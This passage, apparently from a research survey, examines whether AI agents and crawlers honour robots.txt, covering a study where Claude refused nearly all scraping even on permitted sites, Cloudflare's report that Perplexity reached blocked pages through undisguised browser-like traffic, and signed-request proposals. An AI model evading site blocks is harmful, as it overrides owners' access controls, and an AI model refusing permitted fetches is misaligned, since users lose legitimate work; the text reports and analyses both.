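Claude's 99.7% is not really a sign of obedience, because when told to ignore the rules, it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the 269 sites that had no prohibition. Imperial and colleagues think the wording of the request may have triggered its safety training. A site operator who counted only forbidden fetches would give Claude an almost perfect score.

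These rates do not directly measure compliance with RFC 9309. Of the 1,626 sites, 1,024 prohibit scraping only in their terms of service, which a crawler following the standard does not have to read. Some of the other 602 forbid only certain named AI crawlers, and a rule for ClaudeBot does not apply to a different program. The models are also no longer the newest.

Even so, a developer who wants an agent to follow robots.txt should probably put the check in the fetching software, much as the adapters for BSPL protocols do, rather than rely on the model to do it. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never held back when it had a plain fetching tool, while Claude-User, Anthropic's own fetcher, almost always had a recent copy of the rules.

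### Cloudflare's case against Perplexity

Cloudflare's August 2025 post was mainly about Perplexity, an AI search engine, and used ChatGPT as a favourable comparison. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity was still getting their content even though they had forbidden its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with a firewall, which refuses requests instead of discouraging them.

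Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, forbade all crawlers in robots.txt and blocked the two crawlers that Perplexity had declared. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about these sites, it described the pages in detail. Cloudflare also reported that after a block, requests came from what appeared to be an ordinary Chrome browser, using addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It estimated that Cloudflare's network received 3 to 6 million such requests a day from Perplexity, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's declared name. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

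Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that Perplexity attributed the requests to BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers, and put its own share at less than 45,000 a day. That would be at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's lower estimate. PC Gamer quotes Perplexity as also suggesting that Cloudflare had wanted publicity.

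If Perplexity's figure is right, Cloudflare's estimate of the volume is wrong. But Perplexity's reply does not explain how it could describe pages on the test sites that its declared crawlers could not reach. Some other program must have fetched those pages for it, whoever owned that program. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny that its agents bypass robots.txt, but argued that they were justified. This argument works better for robots.txt, which is only a request, than for the firewall, which customers had set up to block crawlers.

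The companies did not publish enough for outsiders to settle the dispute over volume. Cloudflare identified the traffic using machine learning and network signals, which readers of its post cannot check. BrowserBase's records could help if both sides had reason to trust them.

### Whether an assistant is a crawler

Perplexity's justification was that a site willing to show a page to a person should also show it to an agent acting for that person. Its *Agents or Bots?* (2025) contrasts early bots, which indexed sites or checked links, with assistants that serve a user's immediate needs. It is unclear whether RFC 9309 covers such assistants. The RFC describes crawlers as "automated clients", which would include an assistant, but its example is a search engine following links to build an index. Chen and colleagues observe that the RFC does not mention fetches triggered by a user.

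PPC Land reports that Perplexity and OpenAI exempt the bots that fetch pages at a user's request from robots.txt, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file.

Suppose the lawyer asks an assistant whether the bookseller stocks the contracts handbook. If she opened the page herself, her browser would not check robots.txt, and nobody would expect it to. An assistant that fetches the page once puts no more load on the server, so holding the assistant to a stricter rule seems odd.

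But the lawyer never visits the shop, so she doesn't see its other books or its advertisements. The comparison with a browser also assumes one fetch for one reader, which is often wrong. xAI's tool sent a median of six requests per question. Chen and colleagues tested four companies' search tools through their APIs, and three of those companies reused pages for other customers. Perplexity's argument is persuasive for an assistant that fetches a page, answers one user and discards the copy, but much weaker for a service that keeps the page to answer other people's questions.

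The bookseller and the assistant's developer could agree on which requests the assistant made and still disagree about whether robots.txt applied, because the standard has no rule for this case. A better log would therefore not resolve their disagreement.

### Why sites block AI agents

If Venkatraman and Singh's argument applies here, we would expect sites that cannot tell which agents comply to stop relying on robots.txt, and compliant agents to lose access along with the rest. Sites have become less open to AI. According to *terms.txt*, AI restrictions in robots.txt affected almost none of the text in large training datasets in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

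But these restrictions are poor evidence that site owners doubted crawlers would comply. An owner who adds a Disallow line for GPTBot presumably expects OpenAI to obey it, since the line has no other effect. In files that Cui and colleagues collected in April 2024, 13,495 sites named GPTBot, whose operator had promised to comply, while only 2,041 named Bytespider, whose operator, ByteDance, had published no such promise. GPTBot's fame may explain much of the difference, and some of those sites named it to allow it. Still, the growth of these rules suggests that owners objected to AI companies using their work and had some confidence that the companies would comply.

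A Disallow line stops only the crawlers that obey it. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) reports 71 domains that disallowed every robot. An owner who did this out of distrust would block the search engines that comply, but not the crawlers that ignore the file.

Doubt that crawlers will comply is a better explanation for the move from requests to enforced blocks. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt. They also found that the file did little against crawlers that ignore it. Blocking crawlers at the network that carries a site's traffic gave stronger protection, but few sites used it.

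Such blocks can affect agents that have done nothing wrong. Imperial and colleagues found that about 30% of the sites they examined had protection that stopped automated programs from reading any content, including the terms of service, so an agent could not check whether scraping was allowed. Sites often install this protection against attacks in general, so they may not have installed it because of AI agents.

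*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which a large network by default blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements on new domains. The block applies even to agents that follow every rule. Because it covers only pages with advertisements, its aim seems to be to protect revenue. Proof of compliance would not help with that, since a compliant agent still does not buy the advertised products.

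Better information about compliance can make blocking more selective. *Robotcop*, by Martinho, Allen and Duarte, describes a Cloudflare tool that shows website owners which AI services honour their robots.txt files and then enforces the rules. Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's undeclared traffic but praised OpenAI. According to Montti, Perplexity complained that Cloudflare could not tell helpful assistants from harmful bots and so risked blocking responsible services.

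Site owners' doubts about whether crawlers comply probably explain how they keep AI companies out better than why they want to. None of these studies directly separates those doubts from a wish to exclude AI companies regardless of compliance. A researcher could do so by asking owners whether they would readmit a crawler that could prove it had followed their rules.

### Why search engines complied

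The main evidence against Venkatraman and Singh is that robots.txt worked reasonably well between sites and search engines for more than two decades, although nobody required Google to prove that its crawler obeyed. heise online's *Obituary* for the protocol describes how sites gave search engines content in return for visitors. Google fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent. It lost little by obeying a few Disallow lines, while a reputation for ignoring them might have led sites to block it, leaving gaps in its index.

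Site owners had some evidence of whether search engines complied with robots.txt, though no proof. Each search engine crawled under its own name for years, so an owner who found a forbidden request in the server log could complain about it publicly. The risk to their reputations gave search engines a reason to comply.

AI crawlers send far fewer visitors back. In June 2025, Anthropic's ClaudeBot fetched about 70,900 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, according to heise online. Yet ClaudeBot followed the rules in the research cited above, and of the search tools that Chen and colleagues tested through programming interfaces, Anthropic's was the only one they saw requesting robots.txt. The exchange of content for visitors is therefore probably not the only reason to comply. Reputation or legal caution may be enough for a large company with a public policy.

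*Is Misinformation More Open?* cites an argument that violating robots.txt may have legal as well as ethical consequences. Imperial and colleagues point out that scraping can also breach a site's terms of service or computer security laws. A site that wants to sue still has to establish who fetched its pages.

Operators are therefore most likely to comply voluntarily when they use a stable name, expect to need access for years and have a reputation or assets to lose. They are less likely to comply when sites cannot recognise their crawlers, or when they can abandon one identity for another. Both kinds of operator now use the web, so the good record of search engines does little to help a bookseller judge an unfamiliar agent.

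### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would make agents easier to recognise by adding a digital signature to each request. For ExampleBot, it would work roughly as follows:

1. ExampleBot's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
2. For each request, ExampleBot uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is visiting, the current time and an expiry time. It also indicates where to find the public key.
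3. The bookseller's server, or a network such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the server can treat the request as ExampleBot's and apply its rules for that crawler.

The bookseller cannot use the signature to impersonate ExampleBot at another shop, because it contains the bookseller's name.

Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests this way. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the IETF's work on signed identities as emerging, so a site cannot yet assume that every honest agent will sign.

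A valid signature on the GPTBot request in the bookseller's log would have shown that the request came from OpenAI, unless somebody had stolen its key. But GPTBot could sign requests for forbidden pages as well as permitted ones, and the signature would not show whether it had read robots.txt or what OpenAI did with the page afterwards.

Signatures could still encourage compliance by linking each violation to a name. The bookseller could block the offender and keep admitting other agents, which would give operators that value their access a reason to comply. But an operator can avoid recognition by leaving its requests unsigned. If the bookseller refused all unsigned requests, it would also turn away its human customers, because ordinary browsers do not sign their requests either.
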